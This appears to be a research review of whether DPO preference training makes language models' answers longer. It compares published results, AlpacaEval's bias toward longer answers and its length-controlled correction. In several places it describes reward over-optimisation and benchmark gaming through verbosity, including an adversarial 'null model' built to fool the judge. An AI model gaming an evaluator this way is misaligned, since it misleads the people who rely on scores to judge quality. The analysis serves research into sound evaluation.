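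The study also reports weak correlations with length, −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, neither statistically significant. The p-values imply only about 100 and 50 data points, so these are probably correlations across training runs or checkpoints. Unlike the Pythia regressions, they don't test whether the implicit reward tracks length from one answer to the next.

The evidence for over-optimisation comes from several model families, but the finding that larger models rely less on length comes from three Pythia models writing short summaries. Among those three, the clearest difference is between the 1-billion-parameter model and the other two. These results are too limited to predict whether a model ten times the size of the largest one would rely less on length, or by how much.

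## On which models and data does the effect appear, and where is it absent?

Some DPO runs leave answers about as long as before, and a few shorten them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report two clear reductions in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. The paper introduces a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others, but both reductions occurred with ordinary DPO. Lu and colleagues found no change in one model's answer length after training on the same data that lengthened another model's answers by 42%.

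The table compares mean answer lengths before and after DPO on the same test prompts, ordered from the largest increase to the largest decrease.

| Starting model | Preference pairs | Test prompts | Before | After | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | Nectar | AlpacaEval 2 | 1,376 characters | 2,058 | +50% | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
| Tulu 2 13B SFT | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 262 tokens | 372 | +42% | Lu and colleagues |
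| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 167 tokens | 235 | +41% | Liu, Bai and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MultiPref | MultiPref | 310 tokens | 378 | +22% | Ferrara and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 326 tokens | 393 | +21% | Liu, Bai and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 373 tokens | 437 | +17% | Liu, Bai and colleagues |
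| Mistral 7B Instruct | Own answers, ranked by PairRM | AlpacaEval 2 | 1,676 characters | 1,723 | +3% | *Self-Play Preference Optimization* |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 421 tokens | 422 | 0% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own answers, ranked by PairRM | Arena-Hard | 580 tokens | 533 | −8% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | 359 tokens | 321 | −11% | Liu, Bai and colleagues |
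| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard | 1,254 tokens | 921 | −27% | Huang and colleagues |

Llama 3 8B Instruct appears in three rows, which show a 21% rise in response length, no change, and an 8% fall. The two Qwen2 rows are for the same trained model, whose answers got longer on one benchmark and shorter on the other. The choice of test prompts can therefore determine whether a study reports length inflation.

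### Shorter answers on Arena-Hard

Huang and colleagues took the DPO models in their comparison from *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. One DPO model started from a Llama 3 8B base model fine-tuned on synthetic conversations and was then trained on UltraFeedback. The other started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. That model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, picked the best and the worst to form the preference pairs.

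On Arena-Hard, DPO cut the mean answer from 1,254 to 921 tokens for the fine-tuned base model and from 580 to 533 for the Instruct model. Their win rates against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 9.9% to 38.5% and from 37.6% to 54.0%, respectively, far more than the variation across three repeated evaluations. *SimPO* reports win rates of 15.9% and 32.6% for what should be the same two DPO models, so the win rates depend heavily on how the benchmark is run.

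The preference data explain the smaller reduction fairly well. In the Instruct model's pairs, chosen answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones, averaging 357 tokens against 366, so a length penalty had little to correct. The R-DPO version averaged 524 tokens, only 9 fewer than ordinary DPO, and had a similar win rate.

The larger reduction is harder to explain, because chosen answers in UltraFeedback averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, a 14% gap that should have encouraged longer answers.

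### Did runaway answers cause the larger drop?

The fine-tuned base model may often have failed to stop. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 new tokens on Arena-Hard and set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most probable next token. A model that starts repeating a sentence can then easily continue until it reaches the token limit. The paper does not report how many answers did so, but several of its figures suggest that it happened often.

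First, 1,254 tokens is implausibly long for this kind of model. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, at least 24% of answers would have to exceed 1,000 tokens to produce that mean. A similar fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in the study by Liu, Bai and colleagues averaged only 167 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. Answers to Arena-Hard questions tend to be longer, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's were only about 1.8 times as long, averaging 580 tokens there and 326 on AlpacaEval 2. At the same ratio, the fine-tuned model would average about 300 tokens on Arena-Hard.

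DPO could have lengthened typical answers considerably even though the mean fell by 27%, because fewer answers may have run to the cap. If the SFT model's answers that ended normally averaged 300 tokens, 55% of its answers must have reached the cap to produce a mean of 1,254. If DPO then lengthened normal answers by 40%, to 420 tokens, as it did for the similar model on AlpacaEval 2, a mean of 921 would require 31% of answers to reach the cap. These shares are guesses.

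The AlpacaEval results also suggest that the fine-tuned model wrote longer answers after DPO. Huang and colleagues sampled there at a temperature of 0.7 with small penalties for repetition. Correcting for length raised the SFT model's win rate from 4.6% to 9.2%, which implies that its answers were much shorter than the baseline's. They would have been longer than the baseline's if the model had kept running to the length cap. After DPO, the correction raised the win rate from 17.7% to 22.9%. The correction multiplied the odds of winning by 2.1 for the SFT model but only 1.4 for the DPO model, so DPO had probably brought the answers closer to the baseline's length. This is only indirect evidence, because the regression behind the correction estimates the effect of length separately for each model.

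The same calculation for the Instruct model gives factors of 1.05 before DPO and 1.2 after. Its answers therefore seem to have become shorter on AlpacaEval too, so its 8% reduction on Arena-Hard is more convincing than the 27% one.

Results for KTO, a related method that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, also fit the runaway explanation. Lu and colleagues found that it lengthened Tulu 2's answers from 262 to 371 tokens, almost exactly as much as DPO did. But Huang and colleagues report a drop from 1,254 to 516 when KTO is applied to the fine-tuned Llama base. KTO could cause such a drop by teaching the model to stop, even if it usually makes answers wordier.

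If this explanation is right, some of the rise in Arena-Hard win rate came from repairing broken answers. The median length and the share of answers at the cap, both easy to compute from the saved outputs, would show how much.

### Three results for Llama 3 8B Instruct

When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback for three epochs at β = 0.1, its mean answer on AlpacaEval 2 went from 421 to 422 tokens. This result is also hard to interpret, because they suggest that the length was stable only after Meta had already put the model through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. Tulu 2 13B SFT, by contrast, had received only supervised fine-tuning.

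The two runs also used different learning rates, 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama and 10⁻⁶ for Tulu. A lower rate usually changes a model less, and Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 22.9% to 23.2%, while Tulu's rose from 10.0% to 15.0%. The absence of growth in length may therefore reflect how little DPO affected Llama's answers to these prompts. But the learning rate was high enough to change the model, because SamPO, which equalises the number of tokens counted in each pair, used the same rate and number of epochs and cut Llama's mean response length to 375 tokens while raising its length-controlled win rate to 32.0%.

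A series of shorter SamPO runs suggests that β matters too. After one epoch, mean length was 420 tokens at β = 0.1, 396 at 0.05 and 317 at 0.01. Values above 0.1 also left the mean within a few tokens of the starting length. A smaller β made answers shorter in these runs, where the token counts were equalised, but longer in ordinary DPO on Pythia. In both cases a smaller β allows a larger change, and something else determines its direction.

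Liu, Bai and colleagues used the same model, dataset and β but got a different result, with answers growing from 326 to 393 tokens after DPO. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, so the starting lengths should have been similar, but they differ by 95 tokens. Differences in sampling or prompt format could explain this gap, and could also hide or exaggerate growth. After DPO, the lengths in the two studies are much closer, at 422 and 393 tokens.

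The run in Huang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that DPO can improve Llama 3 8B Instruct without making its answers longer. Its answers became shorter, and its scores rose substantially on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. But the model was trained on its own answers, as ranked by PairRM, so the result does not show that DPO on UltraFeedback would also avoid lengthening its answers.

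### Training on shorter chosen answers

If DPO follows the length preference in its data, training on pairs whose chosen answer is the shorter one should make the model write less. Lu and colleagues built such a dataset from UltraFeedback but measured only accuracy after training on it. Yamamoto and Kawahara report lengths for ordinary DPO, the baseline for their method, SD-DPO.

They wanted to make a model better at recalling facts from documents in its recent training data. They first trained each model on synthetic text about the documents, then built preference pairs from questions about those documents. The chosen answer was a short reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own attempt, which was usually longer. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions, and AToKE asks about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club. All figures are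 word counts, with medians in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Test and model | Mean chosen | Mean rejected | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B Instruct, lower learning rate | 61 | 135 | 28 (11) | 15 (5) |
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B Instruct, higher learning rate | 61 | 135 | 28 (11) | 223 (35) |
| AToKE, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 7 | 6 (4) | 40 (3) |
| AToKE, Qwen3 8B | 3 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
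| AToKE, Gemma4 E2B | 3 | 14 | 10 | 3 |

The chosen and rejected lengths for QuALITY are for the multiple-choice pairs. Half of the QuALITY pairs were free-text versions, where the gap was even wider (73 words against 254).

Mean length fell in three of the five runs. In the AToKE run with Llama, the mean rose from 6 to 40 words, but the median fell from 4 to 3. Much of the rise came from the 1.9% of answers that exceeded 1,000 words, a length practically none reached before DPO. These answers contribute at least 19 of the 40 words. The paper says that ordinary DPO never produced the endless repetition seen in early SD-DPO runs, which is hard to reconcile with answers of over 1,000 words to questions that need about three.

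In the first QuALITY run, DPO made answers shorter. They averaged 15 words after training, far below the 61 of the chosen answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that lowering the probability of long, correct answers also discouraged the model from giving reasons. However, the model was already brief before DPO. Its answers to the test questions averaged 28 words, although its rejected answers to similar training questions averaged 135. The model became briefer even though nearly half of the training pairs came from HH, added to preserve general abilities, and those pairs slightly favour longer answers.

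Doubling the learning rate reversed the result. Mean length rose to 223 words and the median rose from 11 to 35, so the increase was not limited to a few very long answers. Accuracy fell from 56% to 47%, and 36% of answers no longer followed the required format. A preference for length in the labels cannot explain this, because the chosen answer was shorter in at least 98% of the QuALITY pairs and the run that shortened answers used the same HH pairs. The DPO loss allows the probabilities of both answers in a pair to fall, and the lost probability can go to long answers that resemble neither. This run is strong evidence that DPO can lengthen answers against the preference in its data, though it did so by damaging the model rather than making it more thorough.

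On the same QuALITY pairs, SamPO unexpectedly shortened answers to two words, "Answer:" and a letter, making them even shorter than under DPO. The rejected answers have many more tokens than the chosen ones, so equalising the counts should have weakened the pressure to be brief. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that with less pressure against long answers, the pull toward the chosen format dominated, but they did not test this. The result is another case in which summing rewards over tokens does not by itself predict whether answers get longer or shorter.

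### Longer answers from balanced pairs

SD-DPO made answers much longer. It uses a language model to check whether each rejected answer is factually correct. If so, the rejected and preferred answers differ mainly in style, and SD-DPO reverses the preference. It then weights the reversed and unreversed pairs so that their overall effects on style cancel out at the start of training.

The weighting also nearly cancels the preference for length. In the unreversed multiple-choice pairs for QuALITY, the preferred answer is about 85 words shorter than the other (61 versus 146). In the reversed pairs, it is about 73 words longer (134 versus 61). The two groups have equal total weight, so the preferred answer is about 6 words shorter on average, assuming that reference answers are about as long in both groups. Yet the mean response length rose from 28 words to 200 at the most accurate checkpoint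 and 382 at the end of training. The median rose from 11 to 140 and then 150, so typical responses became longer too.

This comes close to testing whether length can grow when the labels don't favour longer answers on average. But SD-DPO differs from DPO in two ways that could favour long answers. Its loss leaves out the token that ends an answer, so training doesn't directly teach the model when to stop. An extra term also keeps the long, correct answers from becoming less likely, but doesn't do the same for the short ones. Running ordinary DPO on pairs with the same balance would remove both problems.

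Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the longest answers as extrapolation beyond the training data, like that reported by Park and colleagues, in a direction set by the reversed pairs. Their own inspection suggests more specifically that the model repeated itself or kept writing after it had answered. In 300 AToKE answers of more than 1,000 words, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others. In the QuALITY answers that reached the length cap, the model typically gave its choice within the first 6% of the text. Among the capped answers that still followed the format, 44.5% were correct, compared with 60.0% of normal answers.

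The size of the effect depended on the starting model. On AToKE, SD-DPO raised mean length from 6 to 272 words for Llama and from 7 to 33 for Qwen3, while Gemma4 stayed at 10. Llama's median rose only from 4 to 10 words, so very long answers account for most of the increase in its mean.

### What predicts the direction?

Across the six models that Liu, Bai and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, those with longer initial answers tended to have smaller percentage increases in length (a correlation of about −0.7), but initial length had almost no correlation with the number of tokens added. Models that start with long answers may seem resistant to inflation only because the same increase is a smaller percentage of their initial length.

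Earlier preference training does not reliably prevent the effect either. In the same study, DPO added an average of 48 tokens to the answers of the three fine-tuned base models and 55 to those of the three chat models, whose developers had already trained them on preferences. This result counts against Lu and colleagues' explanation for Llama's stability, and it is the best available test of it because the data and β were the same for all six models. Six models are still too few to rule out a modest effect of earlier preference training.

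The labeller seems to affect length mainly through the pairs it produces. Answers have grown longer after training on labels from people, GPT-4 and large reward models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, GPT-4o's labels also led to longer answers than labels based on model size. With PairRM, which tends to choose shorter answers, length rose by only 3% for Mistral in the first round and fell by 8% for Llama. But the labeller alone does not determine the result. The Snorkel model's answers grew much more over three rounds with PairRM, and GPT-4's labels on UltraFeedback left Llama's length unchanged in one run. The PairRM and UltraFeedback runs also differ in who wrote the answers, since the model being trained wrote those in the PairRM pairs.

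The sign of the data length gap is the best predictor of the four. DPO usually lengthens the output when chosen answers are longer than rejected ones, and usually shortens typical answers when chosen answers are shorter, as it did for Llama on Arena-Hard and in four of the five runs on short reference answers. This pattern comes from comparing studies that used different models and tests, and few cases have a negative gap, most of them from one paper on factual recall.

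The size of the gap is much less informative. HH has a gap of only 5% but has produced some of the largest growth, while UltraFeedback's 14% gap has produced increases from zero to 42%. Dividing the gap by β gave roughly the right growth for Pythia, but for UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 it predicts an increase of about 340 tokens, while the actual increases in eight runs evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 1 to 110. The estimate describes DPO's ideal solution, which these runs may not have reached.

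The correlation between length and likelihood does not reliably predict output length. *SimPO* measured the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token on held-out data. It was 0.59 for DPO, 0.34 for SimPO, and 0.82 for a version of SimPO that added up log-probabilities without dividing by length. That last version wrote long, repetitive text. The paper argues that DPO's division by the reference probability partly counteracts length bias, which would help explain why DPO does not always inflate length. Despite DPO's stronger correlation, its answers in the same paper were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. On Arena-Hard, Huang and colleagues found DPO's answers longer than SimPO's, by 125 tokens when training started from the fine-tuned base model and by 28 when it started from the Instruct model.

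## Did open chat models rise on leaderboards by writing longer answers?

In 2023 and 2024, longer answers probably helped some open chat models (models whose weights anyone can download) rise on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with GPT-4 as its judge. Several of the highest-ranked open models wrote unusually long answers, and they fell in the rankings when the maintainers began correcting for length in 2024. DPO's role is less clear, because the models that fell differed from the others in several ways, and the correction raised the score of at least one well-known DPO model.

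### How AlpacaEval favoured long answers

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark as a set of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people asked a public demonstration of the chatbot Alpaca. For each instruction, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The first version used GPT-4 as the judge and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. The second baseline is much harder to beat, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. One DPO model, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, scored 95.1% on the first version and 16.0% on the second.

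AlpacaEval's original judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, according to the benchmark's documentation. People did so 64% of the time, and because the two biases were similar, AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length. But a leaderboard also gives model developers a reason to change their models. If they keep whichever version scores highest, even a mild preference for length will favour longer answers over time, whether or not anyone tries to exploit it.

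Length can predict individual verdicts well but still be poor at predicting which model is better. A rule in the documentation that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human annotators on 62% of pairs, not far below the 66% for a single annotator. However, the rule's ranking of whole models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. These correlations are rough because the ranking test included only nine models.

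Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer could easily exploit the bias. They changed only the instruction, telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. The detailed instruction also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, which would have put it just above the standard version of GPT-4 (23.6%) on the March 2024 leaderboard. Some of the difference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than their length.

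An early version of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* had a column for answer length and a note that the judges might favour longer answers, but it did not adjust win rates for length.

### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

The clearest published comparison is in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on a mixture of instruction data and called the results Tülu 2. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback for three epochs and tested each model before and after on the first version of AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, both of which use GPT-4 as judge.

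| Size | Win rate | Mean length | Change in length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% → 85.1% | 1,248 → 1,437 | +15% | 6.30 → 6.27 |
| 13B | 78.9% → 89.5% | 1,034 → 1,414 | +37% | 6.70 → 7.00 |
| 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% | 1,011 → 1,414 | +40% | 7.49 → 7.89 |

The paper gives no unit for length, but it is almost certainly characters, because the paper's figure for GPT-4 Turbo (2,041) is close to the 2,049 characters on the later leaderboard. The identical lengths of the two larger DPO models may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the growth at 13B is real, since Lu and colleagues also found a large increase when they measured the public DPO version.

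DPO therefore raised both length and win rate at every size. It multiplied the odds of winning by 2.0 at 7B, 2.3 at 13B and 3.0 at 70B, which is the same order as the growth in length. The order is different in percentage points, where the 7B model gained the most (11.2) although its answers grew the least. But a model that already wins 87% of comparisons has little room to add points, a problem that odds avoid. Model size also increases down the table, so comparing these three models can't separate its effect from that of length.

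The 7B model's result is the most suspicious, because its win rate rose 11 points while its MT-Bench score did not improve. Both scores rose at the two larger sizes, although MT-Bench uses the same kind of judge as the win rate. Scores on tests with fixed answers changed little in most subjects, so DPO did not make the models much more knowledgeable, but it could still have made their answers clearer or more complete. A later retest of Tülu 2 with length-matched reference answers measures more directly how much length contributed.

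A GPT-4 judge might also have favoured these models because GPT-4 had scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so DPO was training them to write answers that GPT-4 would rate highly. In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress*, Nathan Lambert, one of the Tülu 2 researchers, describes this as a hard-to-measure form of contamination. Training on GPT-4's scores could raise the win rate through any of its preferences, not just its preference for length.

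Lambert also reports that the 70B model's win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and by 4 in the second, and was only marginally higher after the third. The team released the third-epoch version "for mostly vibes reasons". Choosing a checkpoint this way can favour wordier models if the judge prefers longer answers, but the post doesn't include lengths by epoch, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

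### Snorkel's model before and after DPO

The before-and-after comparison for Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO has to come from several sources. As mentioned earlier, three rounds of DPO made its answers 63% longer than those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, Snorkel AI's starting model. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 roughly doubled, from 14.7% to 30.2%. The 14.7% figure comes from an archived copy of the leaderboard in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide to the benchmark.

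The model ranked third at publication. Snorkel AI then had it write 16 answers to each instruction and used PairRM, which had also ranked the training answers, to pick the best. This raised the win rate to 34.9% and the rank to second. Length cannot explain this last gain, because the answers PairRM picked were slightly shorter than the model's usual answers.

Snorkel AI acknowledges that GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers and says that PairRM might too, which would have made the model wordier and improved its rank. There is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers, but PairRM chose shorter ones, which counts against the claim that it shares this bias.

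Length does not account for the whole rise either. The length-controlled win rate, estimated by a regression that sets the difference in length to zero, rose from 17.1% for the starting model to 30.0% for the version that picked the best of 16 answers. That gain is 12.9 points, compared with 20.2 before the correction. Because it includes the benefit of picking from 16 answers, DPO's own share must be smaller, or is at least unknown. *Self-Play Preference Optimization* also reports that models trained with iterative DPO to suit PairRM tend to get worse on other benchmarks, though the paper proposes a rival method.

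### Zephyr and other wordy high scorers

Zephyr-7B shows that a high-scoring DPO model wrote long answers, but not that DPO made them long. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Their win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval were:

- 85.7% after supervised fine-tuning
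- 86.1% after one further epoch of DPO
- 90.6% for the final model, which had three epochs of DPO.

The standard errors are a little over one point, so the first epoch made no detectable difference. The final model did improve, but its supervised version had already scored highly, and the paper reports no answer lengths for either.

Ivison and colleagues found that the final Zephyr model's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice the length of Tülu 2+DPO 7B's, with almost the same win rate (86.3% for Zephyr and 85.1% for Tülu). They had copied Zephyr's DPO data and main settings, so the gap in length probably comes mostly from the base model or the supervised fine-tuning. Even if DPO had lengthened Zephyr's answers by 40%, as it did for the largest Tülu model, the supervised version would already have averaged about 1,940 characters. Lambert says his team noticed that their models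 were much terser but had no explanation strong enough to publish.

The 86.3% that Ivison and colleagues measured for Zephyr is also about 4 points below the 90.6% that its developers reported. AlpacaEval did not specify a fixed version of GPT-4 as judge at the time, whereas Ivison's team used the June 2023 version throughout. A change of judge could explain this gap, which is nearly as large as the amount by which DPO training changed Zephyr's win rate, but so could differences in how the two teams generated the answers.

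Tunstall and colleagues name their use of GPT-4 as a judge as their main limitation, because it is known to favour models trained on its own output and "those that produce verbose, but potentially incorrect responses". However, one of their selected examples shows why the extra length is hard to dismiss as padding. The question asks for a company's total spending over two years, with $8,000 spent in the first and half as much in the second. The supervised model replied in one sentence that the total was $16,000. The DPO model worked through both years and gave the correct total of $12,000, so a judge with no bias towards length would also prefer its longer answer.

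Some non-DPO models also wrote very long answers. Xwin-LM 13B, from a family of models trained with PPO, averaged 2,748 characters per answer and won 91.0% of its comparisons. Tülu 2+DPO 13B won 89.5% with answers about half as long. Lambert reports that when two models had equal win rates, many people in the field considered the terser one stronger.

### Which models fell when AlpacaEval corrected for length?

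By early 2024, researchers were openly questioning the progress of open models. Park and colleagues reproduce a plot, credited to a researcher named Liu, of AlpacaEval win rate against answer length. The best open models match strong closed ones on raw win rate but lag well behind them after allowing for length. Park and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, among 13-billion-parameter models, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. This correlation doesn't show that length caused the wins, because better models may also cover more material in their answers.

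The length-controlled leaderboard showed which models' scores depended most on length. The table below lists selected models from the 19 March 2024 version that Dubois and colleagues published, with lengths in characters.

| Model | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
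| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Samba-CoE v0.2, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (gpt4_0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM with Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | −7 |
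| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Three open models that had ranked second, third and fourth, behind only GPT-4 Turbo, fell to tenth, eleventh and twelfth. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed from 29th to ninth.

Most of this movement came from other models rising. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters, and most models wrote less than that, so adjusting to equal length usually raised their win rates. The three wordy models lost only 2 to 5 points each, but models that gained 10 or more overtook them. Guanaco 7B dropped seven places even though its win rate didn't change. Many models near the bottom of the table have similar scores, so differences in rank there mean little.

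Correcting for length brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to human votes, which suggests that the corrected ranking is better. On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may favour long answers themselves. Still, if long-winded models had been as good as their raw win rates implied, the correction should have reduced the agreement.

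### Was DPO responsible for the fall?

Dubois and colleagues note that the largest rank losses were among open models trained with human feedback or similar methods. They say the results are consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. That seems right for the three models near the top, but the data give little reason to single out DPO.

Only one of the three has DPO in its name, and its leaderboard entry also used best-of-16 sampling. The Contextual AI model used KTO instead. For the third, Klu's archived leaderboard lists Yi-34B-Chat on its own at 29.7% before length control and 27.2% after it, so the model's score fell even without PairRM. PairRM is the most obvious thing the three entries share, but it tends to choose shorter answers, so it is not a convincing explanation either.

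Guanaco 13B has the biggest fall in the table, and Tunstall and colleagues list a larger Guanaco model as trained with supervised fine-tuning only. If the 13B version was trained the same way, a model can lose many places without preference training. The Samba-CoE entry used best-of-16 sampling and kept its place, so that method did not always lead to a loss.

Some DPO models scored higher after the length correction. In Klu's July 2024 copy of the leaderboard, Tülu 2+DPO 70B rises from 16.0% to 21.2%. DPO had lengthened its answers by about 40%, but they were still much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the correction raised its score. Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose training at Meta included DPO, scored 22.6% before the correction and 22.9% after. A model can thus show clear length inflation and still look terse on a leaderboard, because its answers are compared with the baseline's and not with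 those it gave before DPO.

Correcting for length also did not lower every open model or raise every closed one. Qwen1.5 72B Chat, an open model, gained five places, while Yi-Large Preview, a closed model, fell from 57.5% to 51.9%. Measuring how much DPO contributed to the open models' rise would require comparing each one with its own supervised version on the same benchmark, before and after correcting for length. Ivison and colleagues published this comparison for Tülu 2, but only with uncorrected scores.

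DPO was also popular at the time for reasons unrelated to length. Park and colleagues report that nine of the top ten models on another ranking, the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, had used DPO. That leaderboard consisted of four multiple-choice tests when Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr on it, and a model gains nothing on such tests by writing more. One of the four, TruthfulQA, had a different problem, because some of its questions also appear in UltraFeedback.

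### What became of AlpacaEval?

AlpacaEval made length-controlled win rates its default in 2024 and kept the raw rates available beside them. The correction reduced the reward for wordiness but did not remove it. With the same instructions to be concise or detailed, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Later high scorers depended less on length. Klu lists the five best entries in the last version of the leaderboard, from 27 December 2024, that were not deliberate attempts to trick the judge. Four have a higher win rate after the length correction than before it, and the fifth loses only about a point. The highest entry overall, at 86.5% after correction, was an adversarial "null model" built to demonstrate that the benchmark could be gamed.

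Klu describes AlpacaEval as stale as of October 2026, since its leaderboard includes no leading models from 2025 or 2026. It recommends the automated benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto and the human votes on Arena instead, but does not say whether either one adjusts its rankings for length. Human voting alone does not remove the bias toward longer answers, because the people in AlpacaEval's own data preferred the longer answer nearly as often as GPT-4 did.

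## How much of the win-rate gain does length alone explain?

Estimates of how much of the win-rate gain length explains in complete DPO runs range from none to almost half. Researchers have estimated this share by adjusting win rates with a regression, giving the judge reference answers of similar length, or training models whose answers stay short. These methods define the part due to length differently, so they could give different estimates even for the same model.

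### Adjusting for length by regression

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 comes from a logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fitted to the judge's verdicts. It estimates the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's as

σ( model term + φ × tanh( length difference / s ) + instruction term ).

The model term is the general difference in strength between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, the length difference is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. Its value is 0.76 when the tested model's answer is one standard deviation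 longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

In the invented example below, the instruction term is zero and the length term is 0.61. The length term would have that value if φ were 0.8 and every answer were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's.

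| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Length term | 0 | 0.61 |
| Raw win rate | σ(−1.5) = 18% | σ(−0.39) = 40% |
| Length-controlled win rate | σ(−1.5) = 18% | σ(−1.0) = 27% |

The raw win rate rises by 22 points and the length-controlled one by 9. By this method, the other 13 points, or about 60% of the gain, come from length.

Even if every coefficient were known exactly, 60% would be only one of several defensible answers. Changing only the length of the original model's answers raises its win rate from 18% to σ(−0.89) = 29%, which is 11 of the 22 points, or half. The same length term adds more points to the improved model's win rate because the logistic curve is steeper near 50%. In log-odds, where the terms add up, length contributes 0.61 of the total change of 1.11, or 55%.

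### How well does the correction work?

The main evidence for the correction comes from the leaderboard results. With the correction, AlpacaEval's ranking matches human votes more closely, and GPT-4 Turbo's score depends much less on whether the instructions ask for concise or detailed answers.

However, GPT-4 Turbo is a favourable case. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the raw rate ranged from 9.4% to 23.2%, and the controlled rate varied nearly as much, from 21.6% to 33.8%. In log-odds, the correction removed 78% of the gap between concise and detailed answers for GPT-4 Turbo, 42% for the older GPT-4 and for Claude 2.1, and nearly all of it for Mixtral. The remaining gap may be length bias that the regression missed or a real difference in quality.

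The regression estimates φ by comparing the instructions on which a model wrote a lot, relative to the baseline, with those on which it wrote little. This is a weakness because the model may write more when it knows the subject well. In that case, φ will include some of the effect of that knowledge, and the correction will remove it along with the length bias.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated a related problem by truncating GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a version of the regression without safeguards gave a controlled rate of 25.9%, because the few answers of normal length were all good. Penalizing large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%. DPO runs don't truncate answers this way, but a model that almost always writes more than the baseline also yields few comparisons at equal length,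 so its controlled rate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Regression remains a standard way to correct for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, uses a length correction built into the second version of Arena-Hard. The correction adds length to the statistical model that turns the judge's verdicts into scores, so it changes neither the answers nor the verdicts.

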